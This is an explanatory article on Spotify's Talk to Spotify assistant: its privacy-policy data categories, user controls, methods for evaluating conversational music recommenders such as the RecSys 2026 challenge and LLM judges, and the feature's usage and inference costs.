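| Prompts in AI features | Usage Data | Yes | Yes | No period given |
| Transcripts | Usage Data | Yes | Yes | No period given |
| Recordings of the voice | Voice Data | Yes | Not listed | No period given |

A "yes" means that the policy allows the use for the category as a whole, not that Spotify trains a model on every prompt or chooses adverts based on what people ask the assistant.

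Spotify's general rule is to keep personal data only as long as necessary for the service or for "legitimate and essential business purposes". It deletes personal data in search queries after 90 days. A request to Talk to Spotify may not count as a search query, though, because the policy lists queries and prompts separately.

Only Premium subscribers can use Talk to Spotify, and they still hear adverts in podcasts. Spotify says it can share Usage Data with advertising partners to make adverts more relevant, both on Spotify and elsewhere online.

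Spotify moved transcripts into Usage Data a few months before the launch. In March 2026, Spotify's *GDPR Article 15 Information*, a page about Europeans' right to see their data, still defined Voice Data as recordings and their transcripts. ConductAtlas' *Voice Data Collection*, an entry in an archive of company policies, shows the same definition in the US policy that spring. On 20 April, Spotify updated its non-US policy, describing the change as "additional detail about our data processing". By 28 April, ConductAtlas had recorded a version that treated prompts and transcripts as Usage Data.

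The change matters because Spotify lists Usage Data, but not Voice Data, for advertising. What someone says to the app is now in a category that Spotify may use for adverts, while the sound of their voice isn't. Spotify may have had a more innocent reason for the move, since it makes sense to treat a spoken request like a typed one once both are text.

In Ireland and Sweden, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires a legal basis for each use of personal data. Spotify's *Privacy Policy* (2026) for the Philippines, issued by the Swedish parent company, lists these bases, and the Irish and Swedish editions are probably much the same. The Philippine edition gives "legitimate interest" as the basis for model training, so Spotify doesn't ask for consent first, but users can object.

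### What outside companies receive

Because Talk to Spotify relies partly on outside companies' models, some information presumably leaves Spotify's systems. The US policy allows Spotify to share both Usage Data and Voice Data with service providers, such as those that handle customer support, technical infrastructure, security and marketing. An AI company could count as an infrastructure provider, but the policy doesn't name one or describe what data it would receive.

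The amount of data sent to an outside company could vary a lot with the design. For "How many times have I played this song?", Spotify would need to send the outside model only the question and then the play count, not the listening log. For "What genres have I been into recently?", Spotify might send a short summary of the month's listening or hundreds of individual plays. A spoken request could reach the outside company as audio, or only as text if Spotify transcribes it first.

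Spotify has been clearer about Studio, its separate app. It promises that the outside AI provider won't train on users' data, and Spotify's *Meet Studio* explains that the app stores its memory and conversation history on users' devices, where they can inspect and delete it. Spotify makes neither promise about Talk to Spotify in the launch announcement or on the support page. It may well have the same terms with its suppliers, but subscribers can't tell.

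Listeners may be able to find out who the suppliers are. According to the GDPR page, the technical part of a data download includes "Recipients.json", which lists third parties that Spotify may share the person's data with. The list wouldn't show what each company received. Connecting an account to ChatGPT or another outside assistant is a separate form of sharing, which the user chooses.

### A new kind of data

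A year before Talk to Spotify launched, Gustav Söderström explained what Spotify gains from these requests. On an earnings call on 29 July 2025, he said that Spotify had long learned from playlists which songs go well together. Requests in ordinary language connect words to songs, which he called "a very, very valuable dataset that we are collecting very quickly" (Çıtak, 2025, *Spotify’s AI DJ is just the beginning of a bigger AI plan*). He was talking about features such as the DJ, but Talk to Spotify collects the same kind of data and encourages listeners to provide more of it.

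He reasoned that skips, plays and saves are "pretty blunt signals" (quoted at more length in Ingham, 2025, *Learnings from Spotify's Q2 2025 earnings call*). Someone may skip a song they love because they are tired of it or it doesn't suit the moment. Listeners can now tell Spotify what they want and even what they are doing.

The Bad Bunny conversation shows why this is worth having. When a listener says "make it more upbeat", keeps the next three songs and skips the fourth, Spotify gets three examples of what "more upbeat" means to that person and one possible counterexample. JAM and Text2Tracks were developed without data this good.

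Sharing this data may be worthwhile for listeners, who get music that fits better and also help other people who use the same words. But subscribers already pay for Premium, and the data also gives Spotify an advantage over its competitors. Requests can also reveal much more than plays do. Someone who puts on a sad song may just like it, but someone who says "play something for the drive home from the funeral" has almost certainly been to one.

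Spotify gets less in return for answering questions about a listener's own history. It learns almost nothing new from "How many times have I played this song?" except that the person was curious.

### The dispute over "Hey Spotify"

Spotify has had to defend its use of voice data before. When it launched the "Hey Spotify" assistant in April 2021, the digital rights group Access Now was already worried about a speech recognition patent the company had recently received. Engadget reported that the patent described detecting a speaker's age, gender, accent and "emotional state". Critics feared Spotify could use this information to profile or manipulate people.

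Spotify replied that the assistant was optional and recorded people only after they said the wake word or tapped a button. It said that to detect the wake word, the app listened in snippets a few seconds long and deleted them if nobody said it. *How much of your personal data does Spotify collect?*, by the Australian consumer group CHOICE, reports that Spotify said it had never used the patented technology. When CHOICE later asked about the patent, Spotify declined to comment.

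In the same set of answers, Spotify said it might use voice data to provide "advertising that is more relevant to you". Terms of Service; Didn't Read, a site where volunteers review companies' terms, kept a copy of that answer in AgnesDeLion's entry *Voice data is collected and shared with third-parties*. The site's staff marked the entry as outdated in March 2026.

Some of the old objections are weaker for Talk to Spotify because it doesn't wait for a wake word and Spotify no longer lists recordings among the data it uses for adverts. The worry about emotions remains, but it no longer depends on a patent, since people who ask for music to suit their mood usually name the mood.

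### What a user can control

Users can start a private session on a phone by tapping their profile picture, then "Settings and privacy", then "Privacy and social", and switching on "Private Session" under "Listening activity". They can also ask the assistant to turn it on. According to Spotify's *How to enable private listening*, the setting covers every device on the account and ends after six hours or when the user restarts the app, so anyone who wants privacy for longer has to keep turning it back on. Spotify describes it only as a setting for listening and doesn't promise to treat prompts differently during a private session.

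**Seeing the data.** The steps are:

1. Log in on Spotify's website and open the Account Privacy page.
2. Find "Download your data" and choose from three packages. "Account data" covers the past year's plays, "Extended streaming history" covers the life of the account, and "Technical log information" has the list of recipients.
3. To check a play count, open the extended history and count the rows for the song, including any other versions.
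4. To see what Spotify keeps from conversations, look in the account data for "Voice Input" and "Input/Prompts".

In June 2026, Spotify's data download had a section just for AI DJ and AI Playlist prompts. By November, a general prompts section had replaced it, and this may include prompts to Talk to Spotify. "Voice Input" contains the text of spoken commands, but Spotify doesn't mention including the recordings.

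Sweden's privacy regulator, IMY, fined Spotify 58 million kronor in June 2023 over how the company handled customers' right to see their data (*Administrative fee against Spotify*, 2023). By its own figures, Spotify received about 1.5 million access requests worldwide in 2025, refused two and took an average of 3.9 days to respond.

Removing a song from the library doesn't remove it from the listening history, which Spotify keeps until the user closes the account. Spotify then deletes or de-identifies the history, with exceptions for matters such as legal claims. To delete only part of their data, such as a single prompt, a user has to email privacy@spotify.com. Spotify says it complied with all of the roughly 8.3 million deletion requests it received in 2025, in 15.5 days on average. People covered by the GDPR can use the same address to object to model training.

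Users who type instead of speaking give Spotify no recording to keep, and they can also block the app's microphone access in their phone's settings. Turning off spoken replies only silences the assistant. Turning off "Tailored Ads" on the Account Privacy page stops Spotify from using a listener's wider profile to choose adverts, although it may still match adverts to what is playing.

**Switching the feature off.** Spotify doesn't mention an off switch on the support page, and in the announcement it only tells people who don't want to talk or type to "keep listening like you always have". Users had more choice with "Hey Spotify", which they could switch on and off. They also have more choice with videos, which they can now turn off in the app's settings, according to Engadget's *Spotify now lets you turn off all video*. Someone who never uses the text box creates no prompts or recordings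 through it, but Spotify still keeps their listening history.

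## Testing whether a music assistant works

Someone asks for "something dreamy", and the assistant replies "Here's a dreamy one" and plays a loud rock song. The language model may have misread the request, the search may have found no good candidates, or the ranking may have given too much weight to the listener's taste. A tester who writes down only "wrong song" can't tell which of these to fix, so a useful test measures four things separately:

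- **Understanding:** whether the assistant turned the sentence into the right instructions.
- **Fit:** whether the tracks suited the request and the person.
- **The reply:** whether what the assistant wrote was true and useful.
- **Listening:** whether people kept playing the music and came back.

A good result on one measure can hide a bad result on another. Someone who asks for artists they haven't heard may happily listen to an hour of familiar hits instead, and the assistant can charmingly praise a guitar solo that isn't in the song. *Music Recommendation with Large Language Models* (Epure, Deldjoo et al., 2025) sets out separate dimensions of success and risk for this reason.

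### How nDCG works

Researchers often measure fit with nDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain. The makers of a test mark certain tracks as right for each request, and the system returns a ranked list. A right track in place i earns 1/log₂(i + 1) points, so it earns less the further down it appears. The score is then:

**nDCG = points the list earned / points the best possible order would earn**

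If only one track is right, the best order puts it first, for 1/log₂(2) = 1 point. A list with that track in place r therefore scores:

**nDCG = 1 / log₂(r + 1)**

| Place of the right track | Calculation | nDCG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / log₂(2) | 1 |
| 3 | 1 / log₂(4) | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 / log₂(11) | 0.29 |
| 20 | 1 / log₂(21) | 0.23 |
| Not in the list | none | 0 |

A list with two right tracks, in first and fourth place, scores 1 + 0.43 points out of a possible 1 + 0.63, or 0.88. "nDCG@20" counts only the first 20 places.

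Very different systems can have the same average nDCG. A system that always ranks the right song third averages 0.5, and so does one that ranks it first half the time and leaves it out the other half. Someone who asked for a song by name would probably prefer the second system, because the first never plays that song straight away.

A test with one right answer makes sense for "play 'Hurt' by Johnny Cash". But thousands of tracks would suit "play some chill music", and a system scores 0 if the marked track isn't among its 20 choices, even if the listener likes all of them. Low scores can still help compare two systems on the same test, because both can have good choices marked wrong, unless one has learned how the test's makers pick their answers.

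### The RecSys Challenge 2026

The conference where Spotify presented its search router also runs a competition, which in 2026 was about conversational music recommendation. ACM RecSys' *RecSys 2026 Challenge* lists organisers from three universities and from Deezer, Amazon and the radio company SiriusXM. Each team's system received a conversation up to a certain point, ranked 20 tracks from a catalogue of 47,071 and wrote the next reply. NLP4MusA's *Shared Task* describes an earlier round that used nDCG alone as its main measure.

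Real conversations with music assistants are scarce outside the companies that run them, so the organisers used artificial ones. Choi, Doh and Nam (2025), in *TalkPlayData 2*, explain how they made them, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash playing four roles:

1. The software takes a real person's listening session from a collection that covers 2005 to 2020. It sets aside five tracks as evidence of taste and puts another 16 to 32 in a pool.
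2. One copy of the model writes a profile of the listener from the five tracks and the person's age, gender and country.
3. A second copy picks a goal for the conversation, such as finding songs about love, that the pool could plausibly satisfy.
4. A third copy plays the listener. It has the profile and the goal but can't see the pool.
5. A fourth plays the assistant, with the profile and the pool but not the goal. The two talk for eight turns, and the track that the assistant picks at each turn becomes the right answer.

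Hiding the listener's goal from the assistant makes the conversation more realistic, because the assistant has to work out what the listener wants. The original collection has 15,500 training conversations and 1,000 test conversations. In a small study, 26 people rated ten conversations each, and they scored those from the collection slightly higher for naturalness than real human conversations about music, at 4.15 against 4.01 out of 5.

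The test's right answers are less convincing because each turn has only one, even though about 56% of the conversations have goals that many tracks could meet, by Choi and colleagues' own classification. The listening sessions also end in March 2020, so the test can't show how well a system handles music released since then.

### What the scores rewarded

Teams practised on conversations with the answers included. According to the rules of the Music-CRS Challenge, they then submitted results for two sets without answers, Blind A and Blind B, and Blind B decided the ranking. Each set had 80 conversations. Garg, Jain and Fazekas (2026), in *Multi-Modal Semantic Expansion with Constrained LLM Reranking for Conversational Music Recommendation*, give the official formula:

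**score = 0.5 × nDCG@20 + 0.3 × (judge − 1)/4 + 0.1 × word variety + 0.1 × catalogue variety**

"Judge" is a language model's rating of the replies from 1 to 5. Word variety is the share of two-word sequences in a team's replies that are distinct, and catalogue variety increases with the number of different tracks recommended.

The last term has little effect on the total score. Teams scored about 0.03 on it, which is consistent with measuring the share of the whole catalogue that their lists cover, since 80 lists of 20 can contain at most 1,600 different tracks, or 3.4% of 47,071. If it is measured that way, the term can add at most 0.0034 to a team's total score.

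Garg and colleagues, who finished 37th, also report the top two results. Suresh (2026), in *When the Label Ignores the Request*, and Team Komekami (2026) also entered and published their own results.

| Place | Team | Final score | nDCG@20 | Judge's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hallucinated | 0.689 | 0.619 | 4.75 |
| 2 | volart | 0.587 | 0.397 | 4.90 |
| 12 | sanjeevsuresh | 0.528 | 0.440 | Not given |
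| 16 | Komekami | 0.500 | 0.353 | Not given |
| 37 | semiintelligencn | 0.321 | 0.232 | 2.60 |

Suresh's system ranked the right tracks higher than the runner-up did but finished ten places below it, so its replies must have scored worse. Someone choosing a system for its music would have preferred Suresh's.

These scores also depend heavily on which conversations are used. Suresh's main model scored only about 0.19 on the 8,000 turns of development data, and the version that scored 0.440 on Blind B had only a few additions.

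Yoo and Yoo's system, described in *Two Views, One Voice* (2026), came third among industry teams, with a final score of 0.58. It had the right track in its top 20 on 44% of 8,000 practice turns, and its average score across all of them was 0.221. On the turns where it found the track, it therefore averaged about 0.50 (0.221 / 0.44), the score for ranking the right track third.

Their system ran two searches side by side, one mainly for names and keywords and one for the meaning of the whole conversation. The meaning search was much stronger, but the keyword search found the right track on 348 turns where the meaning search missed it. In one conversation, the listener mentioned the band Switchblade Symphony on turn four and asked for "a heavier beat" on turn six without repeating the name. The keyword search ranked the right track 20th, and the full system ranked it first. Most of that improvement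 came from the meaning search.

During development, Garg and colleagues also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, predict which artist the listener wanted, then inserted that artist's tracks into the list. Doing this only in the nine Blind A conversations where the list had few tracks by that artist raised nDCG by 0.8%. Doing it in 17 conversations lowered the score by 5.0%, and doing it in 54 lowered it by 18.9%, from 0.466 to 0.378.

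The gain is too small to trust. An extra 0.0035 averaged over 80 conversations totals 0.28, about what a system scores when one missing track appears in tenth place. The team had also tried several cut-offs on the same 80 conversations, which makes a small lucky gain more likely. The loss totals about seven points, equivalent to seven correct tracks dropping from first place off the list. Garg and colleagues suspect that the model moved tracks that were already in the right order, but they didn't test this. They left the method out of their final entry.

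Another of their experiments shows how a system can score higher by exploiting the way a test was made. If the last three right answers came from one album, the next came from it 58% of the time, compared with a usual rate of about 15%. Ranking the rest of the album's tracks first raised nDCG on Blind A from 0.277 to 0.388. The pattern is partly real, because people do play albums in order and the pools came from real sessions. But a listener talking to an assistant usually wants something other than the next track on the album. The team left this reordering out too, partly because the pattern might be an artefact of the data.

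### When the right answer ignores the request

Suresh checked the official answers only in turns where the listener asked for a particular song by name. Ordinary code picked out these requests and matched the titles to the catalogue. It found 82 among the 8,000 development turns, and in 41 of them the official answer was a different song. In one, the listener asks for "Mothership Connection (Star Child)" by the funk band Parliament, but the official answer is "Intimate Connection" by Kleeer.

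Most of this comes from how Choi and colleagues made the conversations. The model playing the listener can't see the pool, so it can ask for a song that isn't there, and the model playing the assistant has to choose something else. The assistant also can't repeat a track, so the pool shrinks as the conversation goes on. As it does, conflicts rise from a sixth of such requests on the first turn to more than two-thirds on turns five to eight.

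The code that found the requests seems fairly reliable. In a separate check, 37 of 40 turns it had picked out contained a real request for a song. It also missed some requests, so "half" applies to these 82 turns and may not hold for every request for a named song in the data.

The 41 conflicts probably had little effect on the leaderboard. They make up 0.5% of the turns, so a system that always played the requested song instead of the official answer would lose at most 0.005 in average nDCG. The greater danger is that developers train their systems on answers like these. Those systems would learn to play something else when a person names a song, and their overall scores would barely change.

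Suresh trained two versions of a ranking model. Both could detect a request for a named song, but only one was trained with the requested song marked as correct, a change that affected 1.5% of turns. That version put the requested song first on 66 of the 82 turns, compared with 46 for the other. On the turns with a conflict, counting either song as correct, its nDCG was 0.802, compared with 0.523 for the other. On the official measure for all turns, the two scored 0.1914 and 0.1908, so a developer who looked only at that number would have had almost no reason to prefer the better model.

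Suresh cites earlier research showing that people who look for music usually have a particular item in mind. A test in which about 1% of turns name a song therefore barely tests one of the most common things a real assistant has to do. Vague requests can't be audited in the same way. Suresh screened 125 requests for a mood or quality, such as "upbeat", and couldn't tell from the catalogue which tracks satisfied any of them.

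Real conversations avoid some of these faults. *MusiCRS* (Surana, Namburi and colleagues, 2025) contains 477 conversations from Reddit, linked to recordings. *Reddit2Deezer* (Kim and McAuley, 2026) contains 190,000 pairs of threads and comments. The Reddit users asked for music because they wanted it, and those who replied chose from far more than 32 tracks. But Reddit users write long posts to strangers who don't have their listening history, so their requests are unlike "make it more upbeat". A few replies also don't include every good answer.

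### Language models as judges

nDCG doesn't measure the reply at all. Human ratings would be the best evidence, but they are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often have a second language model do the marking.

Doh, Sguerra and colleagues, three of whom had also organised the challenge, tested this practice in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Evaluating System Responses in Conversational Music Recommendation* (2026). They had four language models write replies for 20 conversations and collected 400 ratings from 20 experts, who judged how well each reply suited the listener and explained the recommendation. The model judges showed "moderate positive alignment" with the experts and did better than older methods that compare a reply with a reference text.

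Moderate agreement is probably enough to separate a mark of 2.60 from one of 4.75, but it is weak grounds for preferring 4.90 to 4.75, the marks of the challenge's top two teams. Yoo and Yoo raised their mark from 4.80 to 4.90 just by showing their model one sample reply instead of three, and they caution that the higher mark doesn't show people would like the replies better.

Language-model judges do better on narrower questions. For *IncompeBench* (2026), a test of music search, language models made more than 125,000 judgements, each scoring how well a track matched a description from 0 to 3. Their agreement with experts reached 0.94 on weighted kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The models' main error was scoring partial matches too high, so the test also has a strict version that counts only clear matches.

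A judge can also help when many tracks would suit a request. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026) describes one that reads a person's history and assesses every item on the list, instead of checking for a single marked item, so a system gets credit for good choices nobody had marked. The judge's instructions tell it to reject by default, because language models tend to approve too many items. However, it works from text and has to infer the person's taste.

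*Comparing Human and LLM Ratings of Music-Recommendation Quality with User Context* had paid volunteers write requests and rate the playlists they got, then had both a language model and other people predict those ratings. Comparing the model with other people is fairer than expecting it to match the listener exactly, since strangers often can't predict what someone will enjoy.

A judge's scores become less reliable when developers tune a system to raise them. One of Garg and colleagues' prompts told GPT-4.1 to reuse the listener's exact vocabulary, and the judge gave the replies 4.95. Their final entry used the cheaper GPT-4o-mini with ten rotating characters, including a "spoken-word poet", and scored 2.60. The models also differed, so echoing the listener doesn't explain the whole gap. But a reply that repeats the listener's word "dreamy" can seem well matched to the listener even when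 the music doesn't fit.

YouTube Music's developers used a judge's criticism to rewrite the prompt behind their recommendations of new artists, according to *Explainable Recommendations at Scale* (2026). The acceptance rate then rose to 74.4%. If the same judge marked both versions, some of the rise may reflect its preferences rather than listeners'. The developers treat this as a step before a live test, which seems right.

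A judge also needs the catalogue entry to check a release date, or the listener's log to check a play count. Ordinary code is better than a judge at checking whether a song reached the queue.

### Melo's live test

To find out whether people keep listening, a company has to run a live test. Wang and colleagues report one for Melo, the system behind NetEase's Muse Mix playlists. Melo works in five stages:

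1. **Understand** turns the request into names and conditions.
2. **Plan** chooses which searches to run.
3. **Execute** runs them in parallel and merges the results.
4. **Reflect** checks whether there are enough tracks and whether they cover the request. If not, it sends a suggestion back to the planning stage, at most twice.
5. **Synthesize** chooses the final tracks and writes a short explanation.

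The first search for "niche Icelandic post-punk" returned three tracks. The fourth stage suggested widening the search from Iceland to the Nordic countries, adding alternative rock and searching for a "cold Icelandic atmosphere". These changes produced 42 candidates and a playlist of 15. Wang and colleagues count this as a clean recovery, but a listener who specifically wanted Icelandic music might disagree.

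The live test ran from 2 April to 10 May and split about a million users into two equal groups. One group had NetEase's existing playlist features, and the other had those plus Muse Mix. The main retention and engagement measures covered all playlist features, including Muse Mix. In the group with Muse Mix, the retention measure was more than 2 percentage points higher and the engagement measure was more than a minute higher.

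Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals or significance tests, but chance is unlikely to explain the retention result. If retention is the share of people who came back, random variation between two groups of 500,000 would usually be about 0.1 percentage points, far less than 2.

The numbers are hard to interpret. The paper gives neither the starting levels nor exact definitions, so the extra minute could be per day or per visit, on top of ten minutes or a hundred. Some users may have been trying out a new button, and the effect could fade after the first month. Others may have switched from albums or search to playlists without listening more in total.

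NetEase assigned people to the groups at random, so the test is good evidence that adding Muse Mix increased playlist use during those weeks. But the comparison group had no Muse Mix at all, so the test doesn't show that Melo's name checks or retries caused the increase. A simpler system behind the same text box might have done as well.

The team tested retries offline because they happen too rarely to have a visible effect on overall use. Even offline, the average obscured their effect. Retries raised the average playlist length from 18.24 songs to 18.45, but the requests they clearly helped gained 17.5 candidate songs each. Suresh's named songs had the same problem, so a developer needs both tests for particular failures and a live test of the whole product.

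### Independent tests of Talk to Spotify

As of early December 2026, no reviewer seems to have published a test of Talk to Spotify that gives both the requests and the responses. An iGeeksBlog article has "I tried" in its headline but describes no results and ends with "If the beta works as advertised". Tom's Guide's *Spotify's new AI assistant lets you talk to the app* (2026) reports that Spotify's suggested follow-ups "work like a charm" and adds seven requests written with ChatGPT's help, but it doesn't say what any of them played.

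TechRadar's *I tried the Spotify app for ChatGPT* reports results for a different product. ChatGPT found the song "Put Down the Duckie" from the writer's vague memory of it, and answered a request for nostalgic punk with a 20-track playlist that opened with Green Day's "Jaded". Spotify's own assistant may use different models and data, so these successes don't show that it would do as well.

### A test to run at home

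A Premium subscriber with access to the beta can run the following test in an afternoon. It needs the subscriber's extended streaming history, which Spotify can take some time to prepare, so they should request it well in advance.

Typing the requests keeps speech recognition errors out of the results. The tester should start a new conversation for each row except row 5, which continues row 4. Language models can respond differently to the same words, so it makes sense to run every row three times, as Wang and colleagues did with their test queries. The tester should save the replies and the queue each time.

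| | Request | Pass if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Play 'Hurt' by Johnny Cash" | His recording plays first |
| 2 | "Play [an invented title] by Cocteau Twins" | The reply admits that it can't find the song, even if something else plays |
| 3 | "Play something dreamy for a late train ride" | You would keep more of the first ten songs than from an ordinary search for the same words |
| 4 | "Play some artists I haven't heard before", then "Add some Bad Bunny", then "Just his recent stuff" | The new artists stay, none of them is in your history, and every Bad Bunny song is later than a date you chose beforehand |
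| 5 | "Make it more upbeat" | A friend who doesn't know which songs came first finds the second set livelier, and row 4's conditions still hold |
| 6 | "Play five artists similar to [a favourite] that have fewer than 500,000 monthly listeners" | Five artists play, and each one's Spotify page shows a figure below the limit |
| 7 | "When was this album released?", with a remastered *Rumours* playing | The reply gives 1977, or makes clear that its date is the remaster's |
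| 8 | "What is the inspiration behind Dua Lipa's Radical Optimism?" | The reply makes clear whose view it gives, and you can find an interview or article that supports it |
| 9 | "How many times have I played this song?" | The number matches your history under a counting rule you wrote down first, allowing for plays since the download |
| 10 | "Play songs I listened to in 2024 but not 2025" | The first ten songs all appear in your 2024 history and none in 2025, ignoring plays under 30 seconds |
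| 11 | "Turn on a private session" | The switch in the app's settings is on |

Row 6 comes from Tom's Guide. Spotify itself suggests the requests in rows 4, 5 and 7 to 11 and has presumably tested them, so a stricter reviewer would repeat them with a different artist, album and pair of years.

Reporting each row separately is better than adding up a total, because a working private session doesn't make up for a false play count. Three passes out of three are also weaker evidence than they look, because an assistant that gets a request right 70% of the time will pass three times in a row about a third of the time. A single clear failure in row 2 or row 11 is more informative, since it proves that the assistant can make that mistake.

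Rows 3 and 5 depend on the tester's judgment, so several people with different tastes should try them. The assistant will pass row 4 more easily for someone with a short listening history than for someone who has used Spotify for 15 years. Reviewers should also publish the date and app version with their results, because Spotify can change a beta without announcing it.

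## Use, costs and the alternatives to Talk to Spotify

### How many people use it

Spotify has not published a user count for Talk to Spotify. It has given investors figures for several related features, and in October 2026 it gave them a figure that may include Talk to Spotify.

On its 4 August earnings call, three weeks after the launch, Spotify said that roughly a quarter of its active users used "AI-powered experiences like DJ". That is about 194 million of its 777 million monthly users. The figure probably includes people using features that free listeners also get, such as daylist, a playlist that changes through the day. DJ requires Premium, which had 300 million subscribers, so if the figure covered only Premium features, almost two-thirds of subscribers would have to be using them.

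Gustav Söderström repeated the figure later in the call, in words that could mean the 2026 launches alone had reached a quarter of users, according to StatementDog's *Spotify Technology S.A. (SPOT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). That is hard to believe, because Prompted Playlist had about 14 million users at the time, under 2% of the total, and Talk to Spotify had barely begun in three countries.

The Prompted Playlist figure is more informative because Spotify also said how many people could use the feature. Of the first 100 million with access, 14 million had tried it, or about one in seven. Spotify said early retention improvements "look promising" but gave no figure, and people who try a new playlist tool are probably keener listeners to begin with.

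| Feature | Spotify's figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI features "like DJ" | About a quarter of active users | Anyone who uses something in a loosely defined group |
| Prompted Playlist | 14 million of the first 100 million offered it | Users so far, perhaps including people who tried it once |
| SongDNA | More than 100 million subscribers | Everyone who has used it since launch |
| Jam | Almost 50 million a month | People who listen together in real time |
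| Spotify 20 | Nearly 100 million in six days | People who opened a one-off anniversary feature |
| Speaking to Spotify | "Tens of millions" | Unclear |

SongDNA, which shows how songs are connected, needs only a tap, and Spotify called it one of the fastest-adopted features it has shipped. Features that require people to think of a request may always spread more slowly. The Spotify 20 figure, from Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify hits 300m Premium subscribers in Q2, adding 7m* (2026), suggests that many people want facts about their own listening, though Spotify chose those facts and formatted them for sharing.

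The October figure comes from the next earnings call. Asianet Newsable reports that Söderström said tens of millions of people now speak to Spotify in English. The outlet's paraphrase doesn't name a feature.

The number of people who could use Talk to Spotify limits how much of that it could account for, and a rough maximum is a little over 80 million. North America had a quarter of Spotify's 300 million subscribers in June, or 75 million. AlphaSense's *Spotify Technology S.A. Earnings* (2026), a summary of the October call, reports that nearly half of Sweden's population pays for Spotify, which adds about five million. Ireland adds two or three million at most. The total includes Canadians, anyone under 18 and everyone the gradual rollout had not yet reached, none of whom could use the feature.

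"Tens of millions" means at least 20 million, so one in four of those people would have had to use the beta within about 14 weeks. If they took it up at the same rate as Prompted Playlist, the number would be closer to 11 million. The claim could be true of Talk to Spotify alone, but it more likely includes requests to the DJ, which works in more than 95 markets, and perhaps typed prompts. Talk to Spotify also works only in English, so it would be odd to specify "in English" when describing it. Söderström may have meant "in plain English", as opposed to tapping buttons.

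### Why each request costs money

Running a trained model to produce a response is called **inference**, and it uses computing power every time. Söderström explained on the August call that software companies used to pay developers once and spread the cost over more and more users, but inference adds a cost that grows with use.

Spotify pays rights holders largely through a share of its revenue, so a subscriber who plays music all day costs it little more than one who plays an hour. A subscriber who talks to the app all day, however, could cost it far more.

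The average Premium subscriber brought in €4.89 a month in the second quarter of 2026, including those on discounted plans and in countries where Premium is cheaper. Premium's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as royalties, was 34.9%, according to The Desk's *Spotify reaches 300 million users during Q2* (2026). That leaves about €1.71 a month per subscriber for everything else, including engineers, marketing and profit.

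Spotify hasn't said what a request costs. The prices and the three listeners below are invented. The prices are based on the assumptions that a short command needs almost no reasoning, a request for music needs one or two model calls, and a researched answer or a complicated playlist needs several.

| Type of request | Hypothetical price | Light user, per month | Regular user, per month | Heavy user, per month |
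|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | €0.001 | 10 | 60 | 300 |
| Music request | €0.005 | 5 | 40 | 300 |
| Answer or plan with several steps | €0.03 | 1 | 10 | 150 |
| **Total cost** | | **€0.07** | **€0.56** | **€6.30** |
| **Share of the €1.71** | | **4%** | **33%** | **368%** |

The heavy user makes 25 requests a day, which is high but plausible for someone who wears headphones at work. At these prices, that person's conversations cost more than their subscription brings in.

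Suppose that 80 of every 100 subscribers are light users, 15 are regular and five are heavy. Together they cost €45.10 a month, an average of about €0.45 each, and the five heavy users account for 70% of the total. Spotify's executives describe the same pattern when they say that use of their products follows a "power law", meaning that a small group accounts for a very large share of use.

Spotify could reduce the bill in two obvious ways. Capping each heavy user at €1 of computation a month would lower the total to €18.60, and 95 of the 100 subscribers would notice no change. Cutting the cost of a several-step answer from three cents to one would lower the total to €25.50, and nobody would hit a limit. The second method depends on using cheaper models or sending fewer requests down the slow path, so the choice between the fast and slow paths affects Spotify's margins as well as how long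 listeners wait.

At €0.45 per subscriber a month, offering the feature to all 300 million subscribers would cost about €1.6 billion a year. Actual prices may be much lower, and many subscribers would never use it. If Spotify was unsure of the price or the level of use, it had a good reason to start with three countries.

### What Spotify spends, and how it hopes to earn it back

Spotify expects marketing and AI together to add about €200 million to its operating expenses in 2026, chief financial officer Christian Luiga said in August. He didn't say how much of that was for AI, but even if Spotify spent it all on conversations, it would come to less than six cents per subscriber per month.

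Much of Spotify's AI spending goes to things other than Talk to Spotify. Its engineers use an in-house coding agent called Honk, which can fix a bug in response to a message sent from a phone. Honk runs on Chirp, a system that sends each coding job to the model that offers the best value and shows managers how much each developer spends on inference. Spotify also spends money on training the Large Taste Model. When "AI spending" rises, investors can't tell whether the increase comes from listeners or programmers.

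The second-quarter accounts also make cost growth look smaller than it was. Operating expenses came to €941 million, 3% more than a year earlier, but they grew by about 18% without the payroll taxes that rise and fall with Spotify's share price. Those taxes fell from €115 million in the second quarter of 2025 to €1 million in the same quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, expenses rose 26%, driven mainly by marketing, cloud infrastructure and AI, as Asianet Newsable reports. Spotify had told investors to expect a peak that quarter, and Luiga said growth would slow from the fourth quarter into 2027.

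Söderström argues that these costs shouldn't cause alarm because Spotify controls them. Headcount has stayed flat for three years, so the growth in costs comes from computing and marketing, which the company can cut faster than it could close a data centre. It can also switch suppliers. He said on the August call that the Large Taste Model is an open-source model that Spotify trained further on its own data, and that the price of a given level of quality is falling quite fast.

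The total bill depends on the price of one request, how many requests people make and how good the answers have to be. Söderström says the taste model, unlike Spotify's older recommenders, keeps improving with more data and computation. If so, Spotify will always have a reason to spend any savings on each request on a better model.

His longer-term answer is to charge the heaviest users. The company can decide how much inference to include in the free tier and in Premium, then sell more to anyone who wants it. "If you want to live in the future, you can, you just pay more," he said. Spotify has begun selling one-off credits that each buy a set amount of computation, so a customer can't run up costs beyond what they paid for. It hasn't said that Talk to Spotify will use them.

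Audiobooks are the model for this. Premium includes about 15 hours of listening a month, and people who want more can buy the Audiobooks+ add-on, which brings in more than $100 million a year. That is a success for a product sold in only a few markets, but about half a percent of Spotify's 2025 revenue of €17 billion.

Spotify plans a tool that lets fans make AI remixes and covers of real songs. The Financial Times reported that the company is considering charging $4 to $5 a month for it on top of Premium, according to Infobae's *Spotify tendría para 2027 un servicio de pago para remezclar canciones* (2026). The average subscriber pays the equivalent of $5.69, so the add-on would nearly double their bill. The tool could launch in early 2027. Universal Music, the independent labels' group Merlin and the French company Believe have signed licences, while Sony and Warner were still negotiating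 in late October.

Credits suit remixes better than they suit conversation. Listeners can decide whether a remix they made was worth the money, but they would reasonably resent paying to correct the service's mistake by saying "not this one, something warmer". Charging for each request would also discourage the back-and-forth that Spotify learns from. If Spotify ever limits Talk to Spotify, it would make sense to leave commands and simple changes unlimited and count only long, expensive jobs.

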